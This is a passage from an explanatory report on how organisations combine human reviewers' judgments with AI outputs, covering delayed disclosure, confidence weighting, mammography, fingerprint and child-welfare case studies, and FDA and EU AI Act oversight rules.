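The coding of unclear answers may exaggerate the loss. In the news headline dataset, the AI was "unsure" about 65% of the true headlines, and the researchers coded "unsure" as a wrong answer. The tree therefore counts it as a vote for the wrong side, whereas a person who reads "unsure" hasn't received wrong advice. A working system could send such cases to a second person. But the loss appeared in all ten datasets, so this coding can't explain all of it.

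In 1,000 cases with 230 AI errors, the tree would correctly decide about 80 more of the cases the AI got right than showing advice would, and 27 fewer of those it got wrong. Showing advice is therefore better if letting an AI error through does more than about three times as much harm as wrongly overruling the AI.

When errors are rare, accuracy can completely hide this harm. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 prescriptions and is wrong about 20, and the same percentage differences apply. The tree would avoid about 102 needless objections but let two or three more dangerous prescriptions through, so it would look far more accurate. If a dangerous prescription does 100 times as much harm as a needless objection, though, the tree does more harm than good. An organisation in this position could keep the separate first judgment and, after any disagreement, hold the prescription until someone has investigated.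 It would not use a vote, because a second hurried reader could then overrule the person who noticed the problem.

If one kind of error is worse than the other, such as missing a cancer, the tree's designer can also move the threshold that the AI's probability must pass to count as a "yes". At the lowest setting, the AI calls every case cancer, so a patient is cleared only if both people say there is no cancer. If each person finds 70% of cancers and their errors are independent, the pair misses 9%. But if each also clears 70% of healthy patients, the pair clears only 49% of them. At the highest setting, a case counts as cancer only if both people report it, and the pair finds 49% of cancers. Berger and colleagues found that settings between these extremes offered a choice of trade-offs, while a majority vote among people offers only one.

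### Weighting each answer by confidence

The tree does not account for how sure anyone was. A program can use the AI's confidence score to combine the answers without showing the score to the reviewer, much as routing in the fact-checking study used the score to choose who decides.

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) presents a method for combining an AI's probabilities with a person's answer, without a confidence rating from the person. The method needs a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true category. Suppose a doctor calls 80% of benign moles benign, but also 30% of malignant ones. The AI estimates a 60% chance that a certain mole is malignant, and the doctor, who hasn't seen this estimate, answers "benign". The AI's estimate gives odds of malignancy of 60 to 40. Multiplying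 these by 30 to 80, the doctor's rates of answering "benign" for malignant and benign moles, gives 18 to 32, or a 36% chance of malignancy, so the combined answer is "benign". If the AI's estimate had been 90%, the result would have been 77% and the combined answer "malignant". Kerrigan and colleagues report that ten cases with known answers can be enough to estimate what the method needs.

As *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out, the calculation assumes that the person's answer is independent of the AI's output. If the doctor had seen the 60% before answering, the program would count some of the AI's evidence twice, as the radiologists did in their heads. Hiding the output prevents the double counting, but the same case, such as an odd-looking benign mole, may still mislead both the doctor and the AI.

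*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that estimates the dependence between judgments instead of assuming there is none. In the study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs classified the same 4,800 pictures. The method uses pictures with known answers to estimate how confidence relates to accuracy for each person or program, and how strongly their underlying scores are correlated. This correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, but about 0.7 between two people or two programs. Combining a person's judgment with a program's could therefore give more accurate results than combining two people's, even if the program was somewhat less accurate than the second person. The advantage disappeared when the person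 and the program differed too much in accuracy.

The researchers also measured what each kind of information added to the combined answer.

| What the rule used | Accuracy, least distorted pictures | Accuracy, most distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Answers and the person's confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Answers and the AI's confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Answers and both confidences | 92.7% | 72.2% |
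| All of these, and each party's typical mistakes | 93.3% | 74.8% |

The AI's confidence helped more than the person's, perhaps because the AI scored all 16 categories and the person rated only the chosen one. On the hardest pictures, using the AI's confidence improved on a rule that used only the answers by about 7 points. The reviewers saw none of this information, so an organisation can benefit from a confidence score without showing it to them.

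*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* extends the approach to language models. It derives the model's confidence from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, and again learns the correlation with people from data.

Weighted rules have their own weakness when the AI is confidently wrong. If the AI in the mole example gives a 99% chance of malignancy, the doctor's "benign" lowers it only to 97%. The verdict is still malignant and nobody else looks at the mole, whereas in the tree the doctor's objection would bring in a second person. Weighted rules also need scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, and even calibrated scores did not do this in some of the datasets in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*.

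### Letting the reviewer answer first

Delayed disclosure keeps one person in charge of the decision and lets that person revise their first answer. The next section discusses an example, a mammography alert that appears only after a first reading.

In six of the ten datasets, the evidence on "showing advice" came from people who had already judged the same cases without the AI. In three of these, they answered just before seeing the AI's answer, and in the other three they had answered in an earlier phase or session. Having already committed to an answer may partly explain why they tended to stick with it, so reviewers who see advice from the start may follow more of the advice, both right and wrong.

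In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before they follow an AI, including delayed disclosure. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The simulated AI missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

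| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The three designs more than tripled the catch rate without lowering overall accuracy. But people who never saw the AI did much better than people using these designs on the meals the AI got wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay or a button. People also tended to prefer and trust the designs in which they caught fewer of the AI's errors, so a company that chose a display by user ratings could easily choose a less effective one.

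If the people who answered first were typical of their row, about half of them chose the right ingredient at first on the meals the AI got wrong, but only about a quarter chose it in their final answer. Their first answers would have been a much better check on the AI than their final ones.

Professionals behaved very differently in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw from the start the AI's confidence scores, with a red flag on every finding scored at 60% or more. The other eight saw these only after making a provisional diagnosis, and then changed just 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's.

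The flags did influence the radiologists who saw them from the start. These radiologists reported 20% of the findings that the AI scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. The rise was smaller in the group that diagnosed first, from 25% to 40%. That group gave almost all its answers before seeing any flags, so most of its rise must reflect real differences between the findings. The flags probably caused the extra rise in the other group.

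The correct answer is most reliable for findings on which radiologists normally agree. On these findings, radiologists who diagnosed first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group, and 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96%. Both differences are in the direction we would expect if the AI had more influence on the other group, but the difference when the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance. Diagnosing first took no longer on average, though the study had so few radiologists that it could have missed a difference.

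Making a first judgment therefore had different effects in different studies. Many of the volunteers judging meals apparently abandoned correct answers, while the radiologists nearly always kept their own answers when the AI's differed. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists (94% against 90%). Fogliato and colleagues also mention two earlier experiments with lay people. Asking for a prediction first improved accuracy marginally in one and made no detectable difference in the other.

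The radiologists who diagnosed first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. An organisation that relies on reviewers to ask for help would therefore get fewer second opinions in the cases where the tree requires them. Software could compare the first diagnosis with the AI's answer and automatically request a second opinion when the two differ.

### Keeping a record of both answers

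Such a comparison is possible only if the system stores the reviewer's first judgment before showing the AI's output and doesn't overwrite that judgment afterwards. The revised answer also matters because it may be better, but it is no longer separate evidence.

The earlier example of 1,000 cases shows what an organisation loses by keeping only revised answers. After seeing the AI's advice, the reviewer switches to its answer in about 110 cases. The AI is right in 82 of these and wrong in 28. Suppose a second person then settles the remaining disagreements without seeing the AI's output, and errors are otherwise independent.

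| | Advice, one person | Second person if first answers disagree | Second person if revised answers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinions | 0 | 380 | 270 |
| Wrong answers | 246 | 174 | 169 |
| AI errors that pass, out of 200 | 88 | 102 | 122 |
| Catch rate | 56% | 49% | 39% |

The last column is slightly more accurate than the tree and needs fewer second opinions. In this example, the tree is therefore more accurate than advice because of the second person, not because the first judgment is kept free of influence. Berger and colleagues did not compare the tree with advice plus a second person, so their results don't show whether this is also true of real reviewers. The separate first judgment does protect the catch rate in the example, which is 10 points higher when first answers decide who gets a second opinion.

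Recording the reviewer's first and revised answers also identifies the cases where the AI changed the reviewer's mind. In the example, about a quarter of these 110 cases end with a wrong answer, compared with a tenth of the 620 where the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start. If the organisation keeps only the revised answers, all 730 cases look like agreement from the start. With both answers, it could also send the 110 to a second person, or check a sample of them to measure how often reviewers abandon a right answer after seeing the AI's.

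## Systems in use and the rules on what reviewers must be shown

Radiologists in Germany's breast cancer screening programme already work with a form of delayed disclosure. Two of them read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either sees something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of AI software used at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The research team included staff of Vara, which makes the software.

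### An alert after the first reading

If a radiologist calls a scan unsuspicious but the AI rates it as highly suspicious, the software shows an alert and marks the suspicious region. The radiologist then accepts or rejects the alert. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw alerts for 2,233. They accepted 1,077 of these, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. These diagnoses made up 12% of all the cancers found in the group, or one for every 11 alerts.

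Some of the 204 cancers might have been found without an alert, because the other radiologist could have flagged the same scan. The figures also don't show how many cancers radiologists missed by rejecting the other 1,156 alerts, since a woman who isn't recalled doesn't get the tests that would reveal a cancer.

The control group in Eisemann and colleagues' study was 201,079 women whose scans both radiologists read without the software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue. The increase in invasive cancers, counted separately, could be due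 to chance.

Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each scan, so the women were not assigned to these groups at random. The radiologists used it more often for easy scans. The AI rated 59.4% of scans in the AI group as clearly normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Adjusting for the AI's rating and for who read the scan changed the results considerably. Before the adjustment, the AI group had a clearly higher recall rate (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) and only a slightly higher detection rate (6.4 against 6.0). Eisemann and colleagues also ran their analysis on a pretend intervention and found a difference of 0.8%, which suggests that the adjustment worked. But the interval around that figure runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a moderate bias.

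A randomised trial would remove this doubt. To test delayed disclosure itself, it would also need a group of radiologists who saw the alerts from the start. PRAIM had no such group, so it can't show whether the timing of the alerts mattered.

The first reading also wasn't fully independent of the software, which tagged clearly normal scans in the radiologists' worklist before they opened them. This amounts to showing a confident verdict in advance. The control group allows a rough check on the tags' effect, because the AI rated those scans too but the radiologists didn't see the tags. The rates below are calculated from the study's counts.

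| Scans the AI rated as clearly normal | AI group, tags visible | Control group, tags hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 10,000 women | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 women | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists in the AI group sent about as many of these women to a conference as the control group did and recalled slightly more, so they don't seem to have stopped looking. But they found only 20 of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with about 36 if they had matched the control group's rate. The numbers are small and the two groups of women may have differed, so this is only weak evidence that the tags led radiologists to repeat the AI's mistakes. If the tags did cause the whole difference, they led radiologists to miss 16 more cancers, while the alerts helped them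 find up to 204.

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes another arrangement, in which the AI checks scans after the standard two human readings and flags some for a further human review. Based on three phases of use, the team estimated that this could find 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. The AI does not influence the two original readings, but whoever reviews a flagged scan can infer that the AI found it suspicious.

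### Ranked candidates in fingerprint searches

Fingerprint examiners usually see a computer's results before they compare any prints themselves. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) compares a print from a crime scene with as many as tens of millions of stored prints and returns a list of candidates, ranked and scored by similarity. The examiner then compares each candidate with the crime-scene print and judges the pair a match, a non-match or inconclusive. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the order of the list affects these decisions. An earlier and longer account, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011), reports two further experiments.

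Twenty-three examiners each received 160 lists of 10 or 20 candidate prints as part of their normal casework, without knowing they were in a study. They made 55,200 comparisons in all. About half of the lists contained the matching print. The researchers put it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom, so different examiners saw the same pair of prints in different positions.

Examiners missed 27.4% of the matching prints, either by excluding them or by calling them inconclusive. The miss rate was 26.2% with the match at the top of the list, 28.3% near the top, 31.3% near the bottom and 26.3% at the very bottom, and these differences could easily be due to chance. But examiners spent longer on a matching print at the top than on the same print lower down, and when they decided quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower down than one at the top.

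Examiners also declared 49 false matches, mostly for the first or second candidate. Dror and Wertheim suspected that many of these were slips, such as double clicks, because the examiner had declared more than one match in the same list. Excluding those lists left 12 false matches, which were still concentrated at the top.

The ranking may not be the cause of this. The top candidates are also the ones that look most like the crime-scene print, so they are hard for both the software and the examiner. Dror and Wertheim reply that similarity can't explain some of the false matches, because the true match was further down the same list. But similarity could still explain them, since an examiner who overlooks the true match will tend to pick the wrong print that looks most similar.

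In the second experiment, the researchers shuffled the candidates in some lists but left the column of scores unchanged, so prints appeared beside other prints' scores. False matches again clustered at the top. If they also did so in the shuffled lists alone, rank would be the likely cause, but 31 false matches were too few to analyze those lists separately. Examiners' odds of missing a true match were 47% higher in the shuffled lists, roughly the difference between missing 21% and 28%. This is better evidence that the scores influenced examiners, because shuffling had about halved the average score shown beside the matching prints. In the third experiment, however, neither shuffling nor the position of the match significantly changed the miss rate on its own. The scores had weaker and less consistent effects than the ranking.

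The examiners had no reason to doubt the order and scores they saw, so the experiments don't show what would happen if a laboratory openly shuffled its lists and hid the scores. Dror and Wertheim say shuffling would be very simple to introduce, but they thought it premature to recommend any best practice from their study alone, because a good ranking may also help examiners be accurate and save them time. Some jurisdictions let examiners stop once they find a match. If a list of 20 includes the match, an examiner who stops there makes one comparison when the match is at the top and an average of 10.5 when the order is random.

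Forensic laboratories have a similar gap in evidence about blind verification, in which a second examiner checks a print without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. No complete, well-designed study comparing its costs and benefits with those of open verification has been published, according to a research agenda item from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Such research could support existing forensic standards or justify stricter ones. A laboratory could adopt blind verification and still show both examiners the AFIS ranking, because the procedure hides only the first examiner's conclusion.

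### Wrong risk scores in child-welfare screening

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 that a program computes from county records. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home is 18 or higher, the display labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

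Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had fed the program wrong data, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to study how staff respond to wrong scores in real cases, where researchers could not ethically plant them. They calculated the correct scores for calls up to December 2017 and compared them with the scores workers had seen.

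Workers sent for investigation 66% of the calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Their judgment seems to have been sound, since more than half of the underestimated calls investigated in this range led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

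These results are evidence that people don't simply defer to a computer, but the scores may still have influenced them. Workers sent more than half of the wrongly labelled calls for investigation, and nobody knows how many of those they would have sent without the label. The researchers could not reproduce the fault for calls from before the launch, when workers decided without the program. The program did change decisions. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it, while the rate for all calls stayed at about 45%.

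The errors were also easier to catch because most came from database queries that wrongly returned zeros, while workers could open the correct records and knew what the caller had said. Such errors have little to do with how hard a family's situation is to judge, so workers are not especially likely to make them too. If the program had the right data and still misjudged a family, a worker reading the same records might well misjudge it too. The study didn't test this, because it counted a score as wrong only if it differed from the one the program would have computed from the correct data.

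The recalculated scores may also make the workers' judgment look better than it was. County records change as a case develops; staff may, for example, identify a different adult as the perpetrator. If investigations tend to add information that raises the recalculated score, workers will seem to have spotted that some calls were scored too low, when the score rose only because they had sent those calls for investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such changes affected the scores much less than the fault did.

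The display didn't explain the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing workers the values behind the score might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records. The researchers give much of the credit to workers' access to those records. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, an advantage that people hired later would not have.

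### What US law requires clinicians to see

US medical software rules also depend on whether a professional can check the information behind a recommendation. One legal objection to withholding rationales is therefore that doctors who can't see why software recommends a drug can't properly review the recommendation.

The objection comes from an exemption in a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, which takes some decision-support software out of regulation as a medical device. The current official interpretation is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the US Food and Drug Administration issued on January 29, 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

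- it does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces
- it works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgment
- it is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

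Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it remains a medical device and its maker has to follow the FDA's rules for devices. AI that reads mammograms or chest X-rays is a device because it analyses images, whether or not it gives a rationale, so withholding the rationale can't make it lose the exemption. The fourth condition matters for software that works from records, such as a program that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and earlier prescriptions.

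For such software, the FDA recommends that makers describe the inputs, the general method, the data behind the algorithm and the results of validation studies. They can put this description in the labelling instead of on the screen. The FDA also recommends that the software's output include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, identifies the practice guidelines it follows and shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria.

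Much of this material is closer to evidence than to a rationale, since a doctor can check a guideline or a laboratory result without reading the AI's argument for a treatment. An unfaithful rationale might not count as the basis of a recommendation. The FDA doesn't mention a confidence score for each case in its recommendations on this condition. But it does say that doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, so a display that hid every kind of rationale would be harder to defend.

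The FDA's recommendations also don't specify the order in which a doctor must see a program's recommendation and its basis. The FDA wants doctors to be able to apply their own judgment when they make the final decision, which leaves room for a program to ask for an initial judgment first. Suppose a doctor records a plan for a kidney patient, then sees the program's list with the guidelines and the patient's details, and then makes a final choice. The doctor can review the basis before acting on the recommendation, so the program could plausibly keep its exemption. It probably could not if the doctor never saw the basis. Both conclusions are interpretations, no authority appears to have ruled on them, and the FDA's guidance is non-binding.

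The FDA shares the concern behind withholding. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, and says this bias increases when a situation is urgent. It therefore considers that software for time-critical decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. Delayed disclosure would not solve this problem, since recording a first judgment also takes time. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

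The rule works best if doctors use the basis to check the recommendation, and the maze experiments suggest that people are more likely to do so when checking takes little effort.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems in many fields. Louise Yorke analyses its provisions alongside other UK and EU policy documents in a 2026 paper also called *Beyond Accuracy*, which is separate from the paper of that name on confidence scores. The provisions that matter for withholding concern different people:

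| Provision | Who it concerns | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The organisation that uses the system | Output it can interpret, and instructions that state the system's accuracy |
| Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | The ability to interpret and override its output, and awareness of automation bias |
| Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions | A right to an explanation |

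Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has moved them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The postponed duties include those in Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, so it is unclear how much people can do with it before the rules for those systems apply.

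On a plain reading, these articles don't require an organisation to show every reviewer a score and rationale before the reviewer forms a view. Article 13 is about whether the organisation can interpret the output, which it can achieve through instructions, training and access for its specialists.

Article 14 is a more serious obstacle to permanent withholding, because reviewers cannot interpret or override an output they never see. But its reference to automation bias gives an organisation a good reason to ask reviewers for an independent judgment first, and showing them the output afterwards still lets them interpret or override it.

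In the hybrid confirmation tree, neither reviewer sees anything from the AI, and a fixed rule combines the answers. Those reviewers would not be overseeing the AI in the sense of Article 14. The organisation would need to give someone else full access to the output and the power to stop or overrule the system. Giving a junior employee this role in name only would not be enough because, as Yorke notes, Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support.

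An organisation can give affected people the explanation they are due under Article 86 without first showing that material to the reviewer. It would have to keep the AI's output, which auditors could also use. But the AI's rationale may not explain the decision. If a reviewer rejected a job applicant on other grounds before seeing the AI's reasons, an honest explanation has to include those grounds. Reviewers would therefore need to record a reason with their first judgment.

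The table applies both sets of rules to some possible designs, assuming the software meets the other three US conditions. All the entries are interpretations, and no authority appears to have ruled on them.

| Design | US exemption | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer judges first, then sees the output and its basis | Plausibly kept | Plausibly complies |
| The reviewer sees the recommendation and evidence, but never the rationale | Uncertain if the evidence doesn't show how the recommendation fits the patient | Uncertain if the reviewer can't interpret the output |
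| The reviewer sees only the verdict, and auditors and affected people can get the rest | Probably lost | Probably fails if the reviewer is the overseer |
| The reviewers see nothing, and a separate overseer sees everything | Depends on whether the clinician who acts on the recommendation can review its basis | Plausibly complies if the overseer can intervene in time |

An organisation could comply with these rules and still not know whether its reviewers repeat the AI's mistakes. In the 37 documents that Yorke analysed, official bodies expect testing and human oversight but let organisations choose most of the measures and thresholds. One UK testing framework gives the example of requiring reviewers to judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If those reviewers read the AI's reasons first, they may approve some outputs because the reasons influenced them.

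A system that hides the score from reviewers but uses it to choose their cases also needs testing. Yorke had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the UK Parliament by topic, using eight different set-ups. Their accuracy was similar, between 68.2% and 70.3%. But if every answer scored below 0.99 had gone to a person, people would have reviewed 41% of answers with one set-up and 0.9% with another. In the set-up with 0.9%, the model reasoned before answering, and its scores were close to 1 for nearly every answer, right or wrong. This shows that a small technical choice can leave very few answers for people to review. The program may have read the score before the model reached its final answer, so the result is not evidence that reasoning makes models overconfident.
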